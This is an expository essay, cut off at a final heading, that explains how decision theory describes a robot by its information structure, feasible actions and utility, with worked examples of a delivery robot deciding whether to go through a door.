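# Describing a robot by its information, its feasible actions and its utility

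## The three-part description and the decision theory behind it

A robot that works toward a goal usually has to act before it knows everything about its surroundings. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty that developed in statistics and economics, describes such a robot in three parts: an information structure, which determines what the robot can observe; a set of feasible actions, which the robot can take; and a utility, which ranks those actions for each state of the world. Given these parts and probabilities for whatever the robot cannot observe, one can calculate the best action.

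In *Information and Multi-Sensor Coordination*, Hager and Durrant-Whyte (1986) described a robot by its information, its feasible actions and its utility. Both worked at the University of Pennsylvania's robotics laboratory, and their immediate problem was sensors.

### The statement of 1986

A robot with a camera and a touch sensor gets two partial views of the same scene. The two sensors' data cannot be compared directly, and either sensor may be wrong, but the robot still has to settle on one picture and act. Hager and Durrant-Whyte treated this as one large problem of estimation and control. They assumed that a robot's goal and its information about its environment fully determine its behaviour.

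They then borrowed the vocabulary of decision theory. They write that at any point in time an agent has "a local information structure reflecting the ...", "a set of feasible actions to choose from", and a utility that gives it "a preference ordering of actions with respect to states of the world". In their usage, a rational decision maker takes the action "which maximizes his utility".

The phrase "with respect to states of the world" means that no single ranking of actions holds in every state. Driving through a doorway is better than going round it if the door is open, and worse if the door is shut. For the work that remains, Hager and Durrant-Whyte promise "principled means" for specifying information structures, actions and, "perhaps most crucially", the "determination of utility". Whether the utility is also the hardest of these to specify is a separate question, because something can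 be crucial to everything else and still be easy to write down.

They also thought the scheme as it stood was "certainly too naive and general" to solve the problem, because the state of a real robot system is too complex, and the computation too heavy, for one decision maker. They therefore split the robot into a team of sensors under a coordinator. The three-part description still applies, because each member of the team has its own information, actions and utility.

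Little of the theory was their own. They cite Berger's statistics textbook (1985) for the vocabulary. Its chapter *Utility and Loss* begins with the problem that some consequences, such as prestige or customer goodwill, have no obvious scale of measurement, which robot builders also face. The proof that orderly preferences can be represented by numbers is in Morris DeGroot's *Optimal Statistical Decisions* (1970), which they cite. They take the notion of a team from *Economic Theory of Teams*, in which the economists Marschak and Radner studied how best to provide information and share it among people with common interests.

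Hager and Durrant-Whyte also cite Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), crediting Savage with extending John Nash's work on bargaining to group decisions. The citation is a little odd, because the book is better known for its theory of subjective expected utility, in which an individual's preferences reveal both probabilities and utilities. In *From Wald to Savage*, Giocoli traces that theory back to the statistician Abraham Wald and asks how economists came to define a rational agent as one who maximises expected utility and revises beliefs by Bayes' rule. The robot of 1986 is more or less that agent with a noisy sensor and a motor.

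They were also not the first to bring decision theory to machines that plan. In *A Framework for Decision-Theoretic Planning I*, a 1996 conference paper, the computer scientist David Poole credits Feldman and Sproull with advocating the combination of decision theory and planning in 1975. Sproull built parts of decision theory into the symbolic problem-solving programs of the day in *Strategy Construction using a Synthesis of Heuristic and Decision-Theoretic Methods* (1977). The 1986 paper seems distinctive in how much it emphasizes sensing, treating the information structure as something to design alongside the actions and the utility.

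### States, actions and outcomes

A *state of the world*, written θ, covers everything the model includes about the robot and its surroundings that affects the result of acting. *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, a 1999 survey by Craig Boutilier, Thomas Dean and Steve Hanks, describes an office robot that fetches mail and coffee and tidies a laboratory. Each state lists the robot's location (one of five), the tidiness of the laboratory (one of five levels), and the answers to four yes-or-no questions, such as whether mail is waiting, which makes 400 possible states. The states omit the colour of the carpet because it doesn't affect the robot's tasks.

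In a smaller example, a delivery robot carrying a tray to a room comes to a door. The world has two states, one in which the door is open and one in which it is shut. The robot has two feasible actions, which are to go through the doorway or to take a detour by another corridor. An action taken in a state leads to an *outcome*, which Savage called a "consequence", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*. If the robot tries the doorway, the tray arrives promptly when the door is open, but the robot hits the door and spills the tray when it is shut. If the robot takes the detour, the tray arrives late in either state.

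The *utility* u(a, θ) is a number for the outcome of action a in state θ:

| Action | Door open | Door shut |
|---|---|---|
| Go through | 1 | 0 |
| Detour | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The 1 and the 0 only fix the ends of the scale. The 0.8 means that the detour is exactly as good as a gamble with a 0.8 chance of prompt delivery and a 0.2 chance of a spill. Such numbers exist only if the underlying preferences obey certain consistency rules.

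The robot does not know the state. If it did, it could read the best action from the table. Poole, whose own example is a robot trying to enter a laboratory that may be locked, points out that a robot can condition its action only on what it senses and remembers, not on what is true in the world. The robot at the door therefore needs a way to infer the state from a sensor reading.

### From a sensor reading to a belief

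Suppose the door is open on seven visits out of ten. Before the robot senses anything, the probability that the door is open is 0.7 and the probability that it is shut is 0.3. Statisticians call these *prior* probabilities. The robot's sensor has two possible readings. It reads "open" with probability 0.9 when the door is open and 0.2 when the door is shut.

Those last two figures describe the sensor. They run from the state to the reading, written P(z | θ), "the probability of reading z given state θ". The robot needs the probability of the state given the reading, and *Bayes' rule* turns the one into the other:

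P(θ | z) = P(z | θ) · P(θ) / P(z)

Here P(z) is the total probability of the reading across all states. The rule is fairly easy to see by counting visits. Out of 1,000 visits, the door is open on 700, and on those the sensor reads "open" 630 times and "shut" 70 times. The door is shut on the other 300, and on those the sensor reads "open" 60 times and "shut" 240 times. So the sensor reads "open" on 690 visits, and the door is open on 630 of those visits. The robot's *belief* that the door is open is therefore 630/690, or 0.913, after an "open" reading and 70/310, or 0.226, after a "shut" reading.

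After a reading of "shut", the chance that the door is open is more than one in five, even though the sensor misses an open door only one time in ten. Most doors are open, so the small share that the sensor misreads still makes up a good part of the "shut" readings.

### The action with the highest expected utility

The robot now has a probability for each state and a utility for each action in each state. To compare actions it multiplies the two and adds. The sum is the action's *expected utility*, and the best action after reading z is the a that maximises

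Σ_θ P(θ | z) · u(a, θ)

where Σ_θ means "add up over all the states". In a set of course notes written fifteen years after the original paper, Durrant-Whyte (2001), in *Multi Sensor Data Fusion*, gives the same formula with x in place of θ, and calls the winner the *Bayes action*.

After a reading of "open", going through the doorway has an expected utility of 0.913 × 1 + 0.087 × 0 = 0.913. The detour has utility 0.8 whether the door is open or shut, so the robot goes through. After a reading of "shut", going through has an expected utility of only 0.226, so the robot takes the detour. This robot should try the doorway whenever its belief that the door is open is above 0.8. The sensor matters because a reading of "open" puts that belief above 0.8 and a reading of "shut" does not.

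Both "maximises his utility" and the looser "maximised expected preference" must mean maximising expected utility. The robot cannot maximise u(a, θ) directly, because it does not know θ. Nor can it average bare preferences, because "better than" is not a quantity. The preferences must first be expressed as numerical utilities, and the robot can then choose the action with the highest average utility, weighted by its beliefs about θ.

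The safest action does not always have the highest expected utility. In *One-Off Decisions*, a section of their textbook on artificial intelligence, Poole and Mackworth (2023) describe another delivery robot, which can take a short route past a staircase or a longer route that avoids it. The chance of an accident is 0.2 on the short route and 0.01 on the long one. The robot can also wear pads, which soften a fall but add weight. On a scale from 0 to 100, taking the short route with pads has utility 35 if there is an accident and 95 if there is none, so its expected utility is 0.2 × 35 + 0.8 × 95 = 83. The expected utility is 80.6 for the short route without pads, 79.2 for the long route without pads, and 74.55 for the long route with pads. The robot should therefore wear pads and take the short route, even though an accident is twenty times as likely there. Anyone who finds this choice reckless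 disagrees with the utilities, probably with the 35 assigned to having an accident on the short route while wearing pads.

In that example, the chance event happens after the choice, and the choice changes its probability. Pollock (2003), in *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, states classical decision theory in a form that fits such cases. An action's expected utility is the sum, over the possible outcomes, of each outcome's utility times its probability given the action. The two forms are compatible because, when an action in a known state can still have several outcomes, u(a, θ) is the average utility of those outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

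The "probability given the action" can mislead when the action is evidence of something it does not cause. Pollock illustrates this with a case due to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, in which smoking is pleasant and harmless, but a certain gene both makes people want to smoke and gives them cancer. Smoking is then evidence of the gene, so the probability of cancer given smoking is high, and refraining scores higher under the classical formula. But refraining would not remove the gene. Pollock concludes, in line with causal decision theory, that the probabilities should reflect only what the action brings about. The sum over θ above already meets this requirement if θ contains only things the action cannot influence, because the same belief P(θ | z) is used for every action. The distinction makes no difference in the door example, because deciding to drive forward neither opens the door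 nor provides evidence that it is open.

### Choosing an action and choosing a rule

In their 1986 paper, Hager and Durrant-Whyte evaluate a *decision rule*, a function δ that assigns an action to every possible reading. The payoff of a rule in state θ is the average of u(δ(z), θ) over the readings z that the sensor may give in that state. The robot at the door instead averaged over states for a fixed reading.

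Two readings and two actions give four rules, so one table can compare them all. The last column averages each rule's two payoffs, weighted by the prior probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3.

| Decision rule | Payoff if open | Payoff if shut | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go through on "open", detour on "shut" | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.878 |
| Always go through | 1 | 0 | 0.700 |
| Always detour | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.800 |
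| Detour on "open", go through on "shut" | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.622 |

Always going through is best if the door is open, and always taking the detour is best if it is shut. The payoffs alone eliminate only the perverse rule in the bottom row, which does worse than the top row in both states. Statisticians call such a rule *inadmissible*. Choosing among the other three requires the prior, and with the prior the rule in the top row is best. The robot reached the same rule by working out its best action for one reading at a time.

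*Statistical Decision Theory*, a chapter of lecture notes from the University of Bath, proves that this agreement holds in general. A rule's overall average utility is a sum with one term for each reading. Each term is the probability of the reading times the expected utility of the action the rule prescribes for it, under the belief after that reading. Changing the action for one reading changes only that reading's term, so the best rule can be found by choosing the best action for each reading separately. With ten possible sensor readings and two actions, the robot has to compute only twenty expected utilities instead of comparing 1,024 possible rules.

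### Loss

Much of the engineering and statistical literature uses *losses*, which the decision maker tries to minimize, instead of utilities. Durrant-Whyte explains in a footnote that engineers, "being pessimists by nature", speak of loss, while economists, "being optimists by necessity", speak of utility. Changing the sign converts one into the other.

Some texts, including *Statistical Decision Theory*, also require that losses never be negative. Subtracting each utility from 1 meets this requirement for the delivery robot, giving a loss of 0 for a clean passage, 1 for a spill, and 0.2 for the detour. The expected loss of going through is then 0.087 after "open" and 0.774 after "shut", while the detour's is 0.2 in both cases. The robot's choices are the same as before, because adding a constant to every loss does not change which action has the lowest expected loss.

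Losses are especially common where the action is an estimate. A robot that must report its distance from the door chooses a number d, and the loss depends on how far d is from the true distance θ. The usual loss is the squared error, (θ − d)². Its expected value is E(θ²) − 2d·E(θ) + d², where E is the average under the robot's belief. This is smallest when d equals E(θ), so the best estimate under squared error is the mean of the belief.

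Durrant-Whyte finds it reassuring that many decision rules are insensitive to the exact loss, so long as it stays within a class such as the symmetric ones, which penalise an error equally in both directions. Outside that class, the choice of loss can change the best estimate. Suppose the loss per centimetre is four times as large for overestimating the distance, which risks a collision, as for underestimating it. By a result in *Statistical Decision Theory*, the best estimate is then the value that the true distance has a one-in-five chance of falling below. If the belief is a bell curve centred on 2 metres with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the robot should report about 1.92 metres. With the same sensor and belief, it would report 2 metres under squared error, so the 8-centimetre difference comes entirely from the loss.

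## Information structure: what the robot can tell apart

The sensor at the door is useful because its reading depends on whether the door is open. A robot's *information structure* is the rule that determines which observation the robot receives in each state of the world. Hager and Durrant-Whyte write it as a function η, so the observation in state θ is z = η(θ). In their general definition, η also depends on the actions of other sensors, which matters when several sensors work together.

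### States that look the same

Suppose that sensors make no errors and that the detour may be blocked. The world then has four states, because the door may be open or shut and the detour may be clear or blocked. The door sensor has only two readings, so it divides the four states into two groups of two. The robot can tell which group the current state belongs to, but not whether the detour is clear.

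*Visibility-Inspired Models of Touch Sensors for Navigation* (2022) models a sensor as a mapping h from the set of states X to the set of observations Y. States that share an observation form a group, and every state belongs to exactly one group, so the groups form a *partition* of X. This partition determines which questions the robot can always answer. *On the Structure of Information* (2024) calls a set of states *knowable* if each group lies wholly inside or wholly outside it. With the door sensor, "the door is open" is knowable. "At least one way is free" is not, because the door-shut group contains one state where the detour is clear and one where it is blocked.

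The roboticist Steven LaValle has built much of his work on this kind of uncertainty. *Sensing and Filtering* (LaValle, 2012) treats it separately from noise because it arises whenever many states of the world produce the same reading. A more accurate door sensor would still not show the robot the other corridor, so the robot would need a different sensor or a different position.

Real sensors are also noisy, so the same state can produce different readings. The information structure is then a table of probabilities P(z | θ). For the door sensor of the running example, it is:

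| State | Reads "open" | Reads "shut" |
|---|---|---|
| Door open | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Door shut | 0.2 | 0.8 |

In a noiseless sensor's table, every entry is 0 or 1. A noisy sensor can also be described by a function with a second, hidden input. Sakcak, Timperi and colleagues (2023), in *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains*, write the reading as h(x, ψ), where x is the state and ψ is a disturbance that the robot never observes. For the door, ψ could be a random number between 0 and 1. The sensor reads "open" when ψ is below a threshold, which is 0.9 if the door is open and 0.2 if it is shut. This gives exactly the probabilities in the table.

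A sensor reading may depend on more than the robot's surroundings. *SLAM as a Stochastic Control Problem with Partial Information* (2026) deals with robots that map a place while working out where they are in it. In its general sensor model, a reading depends on the robot's own state, the map, the robot's last action and noise. Wheel encoders and gyroscopes measure the robot itself, so their readings don't depend on the map. Readings from outward-facing sensors, such as the one at the door, don't depend on the last action.

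### Readings, beliefs and inferences

In the 1986 paper's formal definition, a "local information structure" is a rule that stays the same from visit to visit, although the phrase can easily suggest the robot's current picture of its surroundings. In the door example, the table is the information structure, "open" is today's observation, and 0.913 is the resulting belief. The belief also depends on a prior. In a building where the door is open on only half of all visits, the same reading from the same sensor gives a belief of 0.818.

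A robot may also infer things from what it observes. If the caretaker always locks the door and the lift together, a robot that learns that the door is locked can infer that the lift is locked too. Near the end of their paper, Hager and Durrant-Whyte extend their term to cover this. They suggest that a logical reasoning program could infer new facts from its stored ones, and that the complete set of facts would form its information structure. Reasoning can draw out what an observation implies, but it can't distinguish between two states that produce exactly the same observations, and this looser use of the term obscures that important limit.

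A "local" information structure covers what one sensor or one robot can tell apart and leaves out what the others can. Hager and Durrant-Whyte's example is a stereo camera, which often fails to find the depth of horizontal edges, and a touch sensor on a gripper, which is good at finding those edges. Neither sensor's local structure includes what the two could establish by sharing information. In their simulated pursuit game, a robot's information structure could contain only its own readings, or also messages from team-mates and results computed from past observations.

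A local description also does not show whether the robot's sensor model is correct. *Optimal Control of Sensor-Induced Illusions on Robotic Agents* (2025) distinguishes the full set of states of the external world, which contains all the agents, from each agent's *intrinsic model* of that world, which may not match reality. If someone hangs a photograph of an open doorway in front of the camera, the chance of reading "open" when the door is shut rises to nearly 1. The robot still uses 0.2 for that chance and arrives at 0.913, and applying Bayes' rule does not reveal the error.

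### Memory and the changing belief

One reading is often not enough to choose an action. A robot standing in the corridor with an empty tray may have delivered its load or may not have collected it yet. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) makes the general point that estimates of where objects are do not establish how far a task has progressed, because progress also depends on what happened earlier and on what counts as finished. The survey therefore treats perception, progress tracking and memory as separate functions, though they may share an internal representation.

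The safest memory would hold the whole *history*, meaning every action and observation so far in order, but this is impractical. Sakcak and colleagues point out that the length of a history grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the number of possible histories grows exponentially. With a two-valued sensor, twenty readings can come in more than a million different sequences.

A belief can replace the history. After taking action a and receiving reading z, the robot revises its belief b in two steps, which one formula combines:

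b′(θ′) ∝ P(z | θ′) · Σ_θ P(θ′ | θ, a) · b(θ)

The sum predicts how the world may have changed from θ to θ′. The factor in front corrects this prediction using the new reading, as in Bayes' rule. The sign ∝ means the robot then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the robot reads the door sensor from some distance away, and that in each minute someone shuts an open door with probability 0.06 or opens a shut one with probability 0.14. In the long run the door is still open 70% of the time. After a reading of "open", the robot's belief that the door is open is 0.913. It falls to 0.870 after one minute, then to 0.836, 0.809 and 0.787. After four minutes the belief is therefore below the threshold of 0.8, and the old reading no longer justifies trying the doorway. A fresh reading of "open" at that point would raise the belief to 0.943.

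The standard model for problems of this kind is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which each action changes the state, a table of observation probabilities, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The robot cannot see the state, so its policy assigns an action to each belief rather than to each state. The belief can replace the full history because two histories that lead to the same belief also lead to the same predictions about every future state, reading and reward. But the set of beliefs is much larger than the set of states. For a door with two states, the belief can be any number from 0 to 1, and for the office robot with 400 states, each belief consists of 399 independent numbers.

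### What a reading is worth

The *value of information* is the gain in expected utility from observing before acting. For the robot at the door, the best rule that uses the sensor has an expected utility of 0.878 per visit. Without the sensor, the best it can do is always take the detour, which gives 0.8. The value of information is therefore 0.078 per visit.

All of that gain comes from the "open" readings, which occur on 690 of 1,000 visits. Going through the door on those visits earns a total of 630, which is 78 more than the 552 the detour would have earned. The robot gains nothing from a "shut" reading, because it then takes the detour, as it would have without the sensor. A perfect sensor would raise the expected utility to 0.94, so no door sensor can be worth more than 0.14 here.

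Suppose a faulty cable flips each report with probability 0.2. The robot then receives "open" with probability 0.74 when the door is open and 0.32 when it is shut. The belief after "open" is 0.844, still above the threshold, and the expected utility is 0.827. The fault removes about two thirds of the expected utility that the sensor added.

If the cable flips reports with probability 0.35, an "open" reading raises the belief only from 0.7 to 0.779. The robot takes the detour whatever it reads, so the sensor is now worth exactly zero. A reading can therefore carry information about the world and still have no value for a particular choice. Its value can't be negative if the reading is free and the robot's model of the sensor is correct, because the robot can always ignore it.

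This limits what one can conclude from counting bits. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle* (2026) derives a lower bound on task loss when a sensor supplies at most a given amount of information. With no information, the bound equals the loss of the best plan that uses no feedback, and if that loss is above zero, the bound falls steadily as the information increases. A particular sensor may still leave the robot well above the bound. The sensor with the very bad cable supplies some information, yet the robot's expected loss is 0.2, the same as with no sensor.

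### When one sensor is better for every utility

Some comparisons between sensors do not depend on the task. Without noise, we only need to compare partitions. If one sensor's groups subdivide another's, the first partition is *finer*, and the finer sensor's reading is enough to compute the coarser sensor's. *Sensor Lattices* (LaValle, 2019) uses this relation to arrange all possible sensor models in a hierarchy of power. Many pairs of sensors are unordered in this hierarchy. For example, a perfect door sensor and a perfect detour sensor divide the same four states differently, and neither reading determines the other. *Lattices of sensors reconsidered when less information is preferred* (2021) extends the hierarchy from partitions to overlapping groups of states and recovers LaValle's version as a special case.

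For noisy sensors, the corresponding idea is *garbling*. A sensor B is a garbling of a sensor A if one can produce B's readings by taking A's and scrambling them at random, without looking at the world again. The faulty cable does just this. In symbols, there are probabilities M(z′ | z), the same in every state, such that

P_B(z′ | θ) = Σ_z M(z′ | z) · P_A(z | θ)

The statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that B is a garbling of A exactly when A is at least as good as B for every decision maker, whatever their prior, actions and utility. *On the Structure of Information* cites the same ordering in terms of loss, where the more informative experiment gives an expected loss at least as low for every loss function.

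If B is a garbling of A, a robot with sensor A can scramble its readings to imitate B and then follow whatever rule it would have used with B, so it can do at least as well. More surprisingly, A guarantees this for every utility only if B is a garbling of A. The proof represents each rule the robot could follow as a list of the probabilities of each action in each state. The lists achievable with A form a convex set. If B is not a garbling of A, some list achievable with B lies outside that set, and a plane separates that list from the set. The coefficients of the plane, adjusted for the prior, give a utility under which B is better.

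Many pairs of noisy sensors therefore have no general ranking. Suppose the robot can choose between its usual sensor and a cautious one, which never reads "open" when the door is shut but misses three open doors in ten. Neither is a garbling of the other. To imitate the cautious sensor with the usual one, the robot would have to scramble the readings so that it never reported "open" when the door was shut. But both usual readings can occur when the door is shut, so it could never report "open" at all. To imitate the usual sensor with the cautious one, it would have to keep an "open" reading as "open" with probability 1.2, which is impossible.

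The choice between them depends on the utility. The first row below uses the utility from the running example. In the second row, the detour is much longer and is worth only 0.4.

| Utility of the detour | No sensor | Usual sensor | Cautious sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.878 | 0.898 |
| 0.4 | 0.700 | 0.754 | 0.700 |

An engineer has to settle the utility before choosing between these two sensors, because which mistake is worse depends on how good the detour is. Hitting a shut door is the worse mistake when the detour is good, and the cautious sensor prevents it. When the detour is poor, it is worse to miss an open door. If the detour is worth 0.4, for example, the cautious sensor is worth nothing, because the robot would try the doorway on either reading. Even after the sensor reads "shut", the belief that the door is open is still 0.412, just enough to make trying the doorway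 better than the detour.

### Sensing for a particular task

Robot builders acted on this dependence quite early. In 1986, Hager and Durrant-Whyte planned to point their simulated pursuers' sensors wherever they expected to gain the most information about the nearest target. That criterion depends only on the amount of information gained. Cameron's Oxford thesis, *A Bayesian Approach to Optimal Sensor Placement* (1989), which Durrant-Whyte supervised, instead bases the utility of a sensing action on the task. Cameron wanted to recognise and locate objects with sensors that cover only a small patch at a time, such as touch sensors, so the choice of where to sense next mattered a great deal. The test system was a camera with a narrow field of view on a robot arm.

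*Computational Methods for Task-Directed Sensor Data Fusion and Sensor Planning* (Hager and Mintz, 1990) gives a general version. The system needs a model of the sensor, a description of the quantity the task requires, a utility for errors in that quantity, and the cost of observing. It updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, chooses the next view by expected gain in utility minus cost, and stops when no view has a positive expected net gain.

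Hager and Mintz's main example is a gripper whose jaws open to between 2 and 4 centimetres, handling boxes on a table. To decide whether a box will fit, the robot needs the length of one suitable side to moderate accuracy, so observing a corner that fixes only the box's position has an expected gain of zero. To choose a direction of approach, it needs the box's position, some idea of its orientation, and the length of one side. To set the lifting force, it needs to estimate the weight, which requires all three dimensions but not the position. Hager and Mintz use squared error for this decision because a nearly correct weight is nearly as good as the exact one. The best place to look changes with the decision, even though the camera and the box stay the same.

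The required accuracy also affects how many observations the robot should make. When calibrating a real camera, Hager and Mintz's system needed between 7 and 18 observations to estimate the focal length to within 0.2 millimetres. For a tolerance of 0.05 millimetres, it needed 20 in one run and 46 in another. With a moving camera, the system found nearly optimal views for simple problems. On harder ones, it used roughly twice as many views as an ideal, noise-free solution would need, partly because it planned only one observation ahead. A single view may give almost no information about distance even when two views from different places would determine it, so a system that evaluates views one at a time can miss the value of combining them.

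Another experiment shows how much the method relies on its model. Hager and Mintz had the system measure a book, which it modelled as an upright rectangle, but they tipped the book to one side. When the system observed only two opposite corners, it quickly returned the wrong size with probability 1. Observing other corners revealed the mismatch, and the system loosened its model, but further observations were then almost useless at the required accuracy. A robot that looks only where its model predicts a gain may well not look in the places where the model is wrong.

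### The least a robot has to remember

Hager and Mintz ask which observation a robot gains most from, while LaValle and his colleagues ask how little a robot can observe and remember and still complete its task. Their central object is the *information space*, the set of all internal states a robot's memory can be in. The full set of histories is the largest such space, and merging histories gives smaller ones. *The Limits of Learning and Planning* (2022) calls a system *minimal sufficient* if removing anything from it makes the tasks unsolvable.

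Merging histories can discard information the robot needs later. The robot goes through the door whenever its belief is above 0.8, so one bit, "go" or "detour", is enough to choose its current action. But the robot can't keep that bit up to date without knowing the belief behind it. Beliefs of 0.913 and 0.836 both give "go". After two more minutes without a reading, the first has fallen to 0.836, which still gives "go", but the second has fallen to 0.787, which gives "detour". Sakcak and colleagues call a mapping *sufficient* only if two histories with the same label still have the same label after the same action and the same observation, so the one-bit mapping is not sufficient.

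Building on the work of 2023, Sakcak, Weinstein and colleagues (2025), in *Minimally sufficient structures for information-feedback policies*, prove that, under mild assumptions, each policy has exactly one smallest internal system that can carry it out. They illustrate this with a world of four cells. The robot can move right from the first cell to the second, up to the third, and right to the fourth, which is the goal. Its sensor reads 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and the robot does not know where it starts. A robot without memory must respond to every 0 with the same move. If it always moves right, it gets stuck in the second cell, and if it always moves up, it never leaves the first. Moving right, then up, then right works from any starting cell if the robot stops when the sensor reads 1, but the robot has to remember which move comes next. In this example, the smallest sufficient memory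 has the same structure as a record of the cells in which the robot might be.

Better sensing can replace memory. Sakcak and colleagues show that a robot can act on its current reading alone exactly when the sensor's partition is at least as fine as the one induced by some successful policy that depends only on the current state. The weakest sufficient sensor reports only which action to take. They then consider a *gap sensor*, which reports, in order around the robot, the directions in which the distance to the walls jumps. This sensor is too coarse to give shortest paths through a polygonal room without memory, because the robot may get the same reading at two points where the shortest paths start in different directions. The sensor is sufficient if the robot also keeps a tree that records how the gaps appear, vanish, split and merge. If a robot has several tasks, its memory must preserve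 every distinction that any of the policies uses.

These results start from a policy that already works, but finding one may require more information. Sakçak and Verdoja (2026) study this problem for *scene graphs* in *An Information-Space Perspective to Scene Graph Sufficiency for Robotic Task Planning*. A scene graph is a map of a building that records its rooms, places and objects and the relations between them. These graphs grow too large for efficient planning, so programmers merge or prune their parts, often by rules of thumb. Sakçak and Verdoja give two conditions under which any plan that works in the reduced graph also works in the full one. Each action must have a single result in the reduced graph, and the reduced record of events must be enough to tell whether the robot has completed the task.

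For the delivery robot, a map that merged "door open" with "door shut" would fail the first condition, because going through the door would sometimes succeed and sometimes not. A map that merged the destination with the room next to it would fail the second, because the robot could not tell a correct delivery from a wrong one. The guarantee applies when an action's effect is certain and a task is either done or not done. It doesn't cover a door that someone may shut in the meantime. It also doesn't determine whether a smaller map would justify a slightly worse delivery, and the robot would again need a utility to decide that.

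## Feasible actions: what the robot can do and knows it can do

The robot at the door chooses between going through and taking the detour. Whoever built the model listed only those two actions. They form the robot's *feasible set*, the actions it is able to take at the moment of choice. The set is easy to write down for the sensors that mainly interest Hager and Durrant-Whyte, because those sensors can report any number as their estimate. But a robot that moves may be unable to do what it has chosen.

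### Torques, movements and whole tasks

A robot's feasible set depends on how finely its designer describes its behaviour. At the lowest level, an action is a command to the motors. Many research arms have seven joints. If each joint could only speed up, slow down or hold its speed, there would be 3⁷ = 2,187 possible commands at every step and, at five steps a second, about 5 × 10¹⁶ possible sequences of commands each second. Nearly all of these sequences are pointless, and a list of motor commands doesn't show which ones would open a door.

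At the highest level, an action is a whole task. The office robot in the survey by Boutilier and colleagues has seven actions. One is "pick up mail", which works only if the robot is in the mailroom and mail is there. Having so few actions makes planning manageable but obscures what each task requires. For example, "open the door" leaves out that the robot needs a free hand, which it may not have if it is carrying a tray.

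Movements lie between these levels, and breaking a task into movements can reveal a hidden requirement. Moore (1980), in *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action*, considers the command to put one block on another. The command doesn't mention locations, but it is defined as moving the hand to the location of the first block, grasping, moving to the top of the second block, and letting go. The robot therefore has to know where both blocks are.

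Real systems often use several levels at once. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) proposed 551 skills for a kitchen robot, each with a short name such as "pick up the can". Each skill is a stream of lower-level commands that move the hand, open or close the gripper, and shift or turn the base. The language model that plans the robot's actions works only with the names.

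The best choice depends on which actions are feasible. Suppose the delivery robot gains an arm and a third action, opening the door itself, with utility 0.85 in either state. After an "open" reading it still drives through, because the expected utility of doing so is 0.913. After a "shut" reading it now opens the door instead of taking the detour. Its expected utility per visit rises from 0.878 to 0.8935 with the same sensor and the same door.

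### Possible, known to be possible, and permitted

"Feasible" can mean that an action is physically possible in the actual state, that the robot knows it is possible, or that the designer permits it. An action can easily be feasible in one sense but not another. If the door is open but the sensor reads "shut", the robot can drive through but has good reason to doubt that it can. If the doorway leads into a ward where patients are asleep, the robot may be able to drive through, and know that it can, but lack permission.

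*CATWAY* (2026) makes a similar distinction for spoken or written instructions, which a language model rates as clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. An infeasible instruction needs an object, a place or a capability that the robot does not have. An unsafe instruction would break a safety rule if followed, or comes from someone without the authority to give it. *Inspect Robots* (2026) tests permission separately from ability by giving four unsafe instructions, 20 times each, to six language models that control robots. Four of the models refused in most trials to mutilate a human-shaped object.

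Defining feasibility as physical possibility also causes a mathematical problem. *Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction* (Yun, Oren and Croitoru, 2022) defines an action as applicable in a world exactly when its prerequisites hold there. The feasible set then depends on θ, so a robot that does not know θ does not know its own feasible set. Poole avoids this by dropping the prerequisites, so that the robot can attempt any action at any time and the state determines what happens. Poole does this because a robot may not know whether an action's prerequisites hold, yet be sure enough to want to try it.

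In the delivery example, "go through" is an attempt in Poole's sense. The robot can choose it whether the door is open or shut, but if the door is shut, the attempt ends in a spill. Uncertainty about what is possible thus becomes uncertainty about outcomes, which expected utility can handle.

### The safe and its combination

The planning programs of the 1970s typically assumed that an agent can achieve a result if some action within its physical powers would produce it. Moore's counterexample is a locked safe. Almost anyone is physically able to dial the combination that opens it, but a person who does not know the combination cannot open the safe this way. If the combination is written on a slip of paper, the person can read it and then dial.

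Moore traces the knowledge that actions require to one condition, that the agent knows which action a description picks out. Anyone who understands safes can carry out "dial 11 left, 22 right, 33 left", but "dial the combination" is only a description, and an agent who doesn't know the combination doesn't know which action it picks out. Moore rejects adding "knows the combination" to the conditions for dialling as too specific, because each action would then need its own special condition, such as knowing the number for telephoning someone or the location for pushing a block somewhere.

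The distinction comes down to the order of two phrases. Write K for "the agent knows that". A person in front of a locked safe normally satisfies

K(there is an x such that dialling x opens the safe)

but opening it requires

there is an x such that K(dialling x opens the safe).

Moore bases a definition of "can" on this second form. An agent can achieve P by a simple action if it knows which action that is and knows that the action is possible and would result in P. For a two-step plan, the agent needs to know at the start only what the first step is and that taking it will leave the agent able to achieve P by the second, which is why the slip of paper helps. For a plan of the form "if Q, do A, otherwise do B", the agent must know whether Q is true.

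That last condition rules out the delivery robot's ideal plan, "go through if the door is open, otherwise take the detour". This plan would have an expected utility of 0.94, but the robot never knows for certain whether the door is open. It can follow "go through if the sensor reads 'open'", which has an expected utility of 0.878. Because a decision rule can depend only on what the robot observes and remembers, a rule that requires different actions in two states the robot can't tell apart is infeasible, even if the robot could carry out every action in it.

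Moore's "can" is too strict for a robot with noisy sensors. A robot that assigns probability 0.913 to the door being open does not know that it is open, so in Moore's sense it cannot deliver the tray through the doorway. In decision theory, it can still try. The safe needs no separate rule either. If the combination has three numbers from 0 to 99, there are a million feasible ways to dial, each with a one-in-a-million chance of opening it. Learning the combination raises one of those chances to 1.

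Skills fit Moore's account less well. A person can know everything about fingering and musical notation and still be unable to play the piano. Moore therefore treats a skill as a physical precondition of an action and leaves it out of the theory of knowledge. Much of what today's robots learn is skill of this kind, and a robot may not know whether it has a particular skill.

### Looking again before acting

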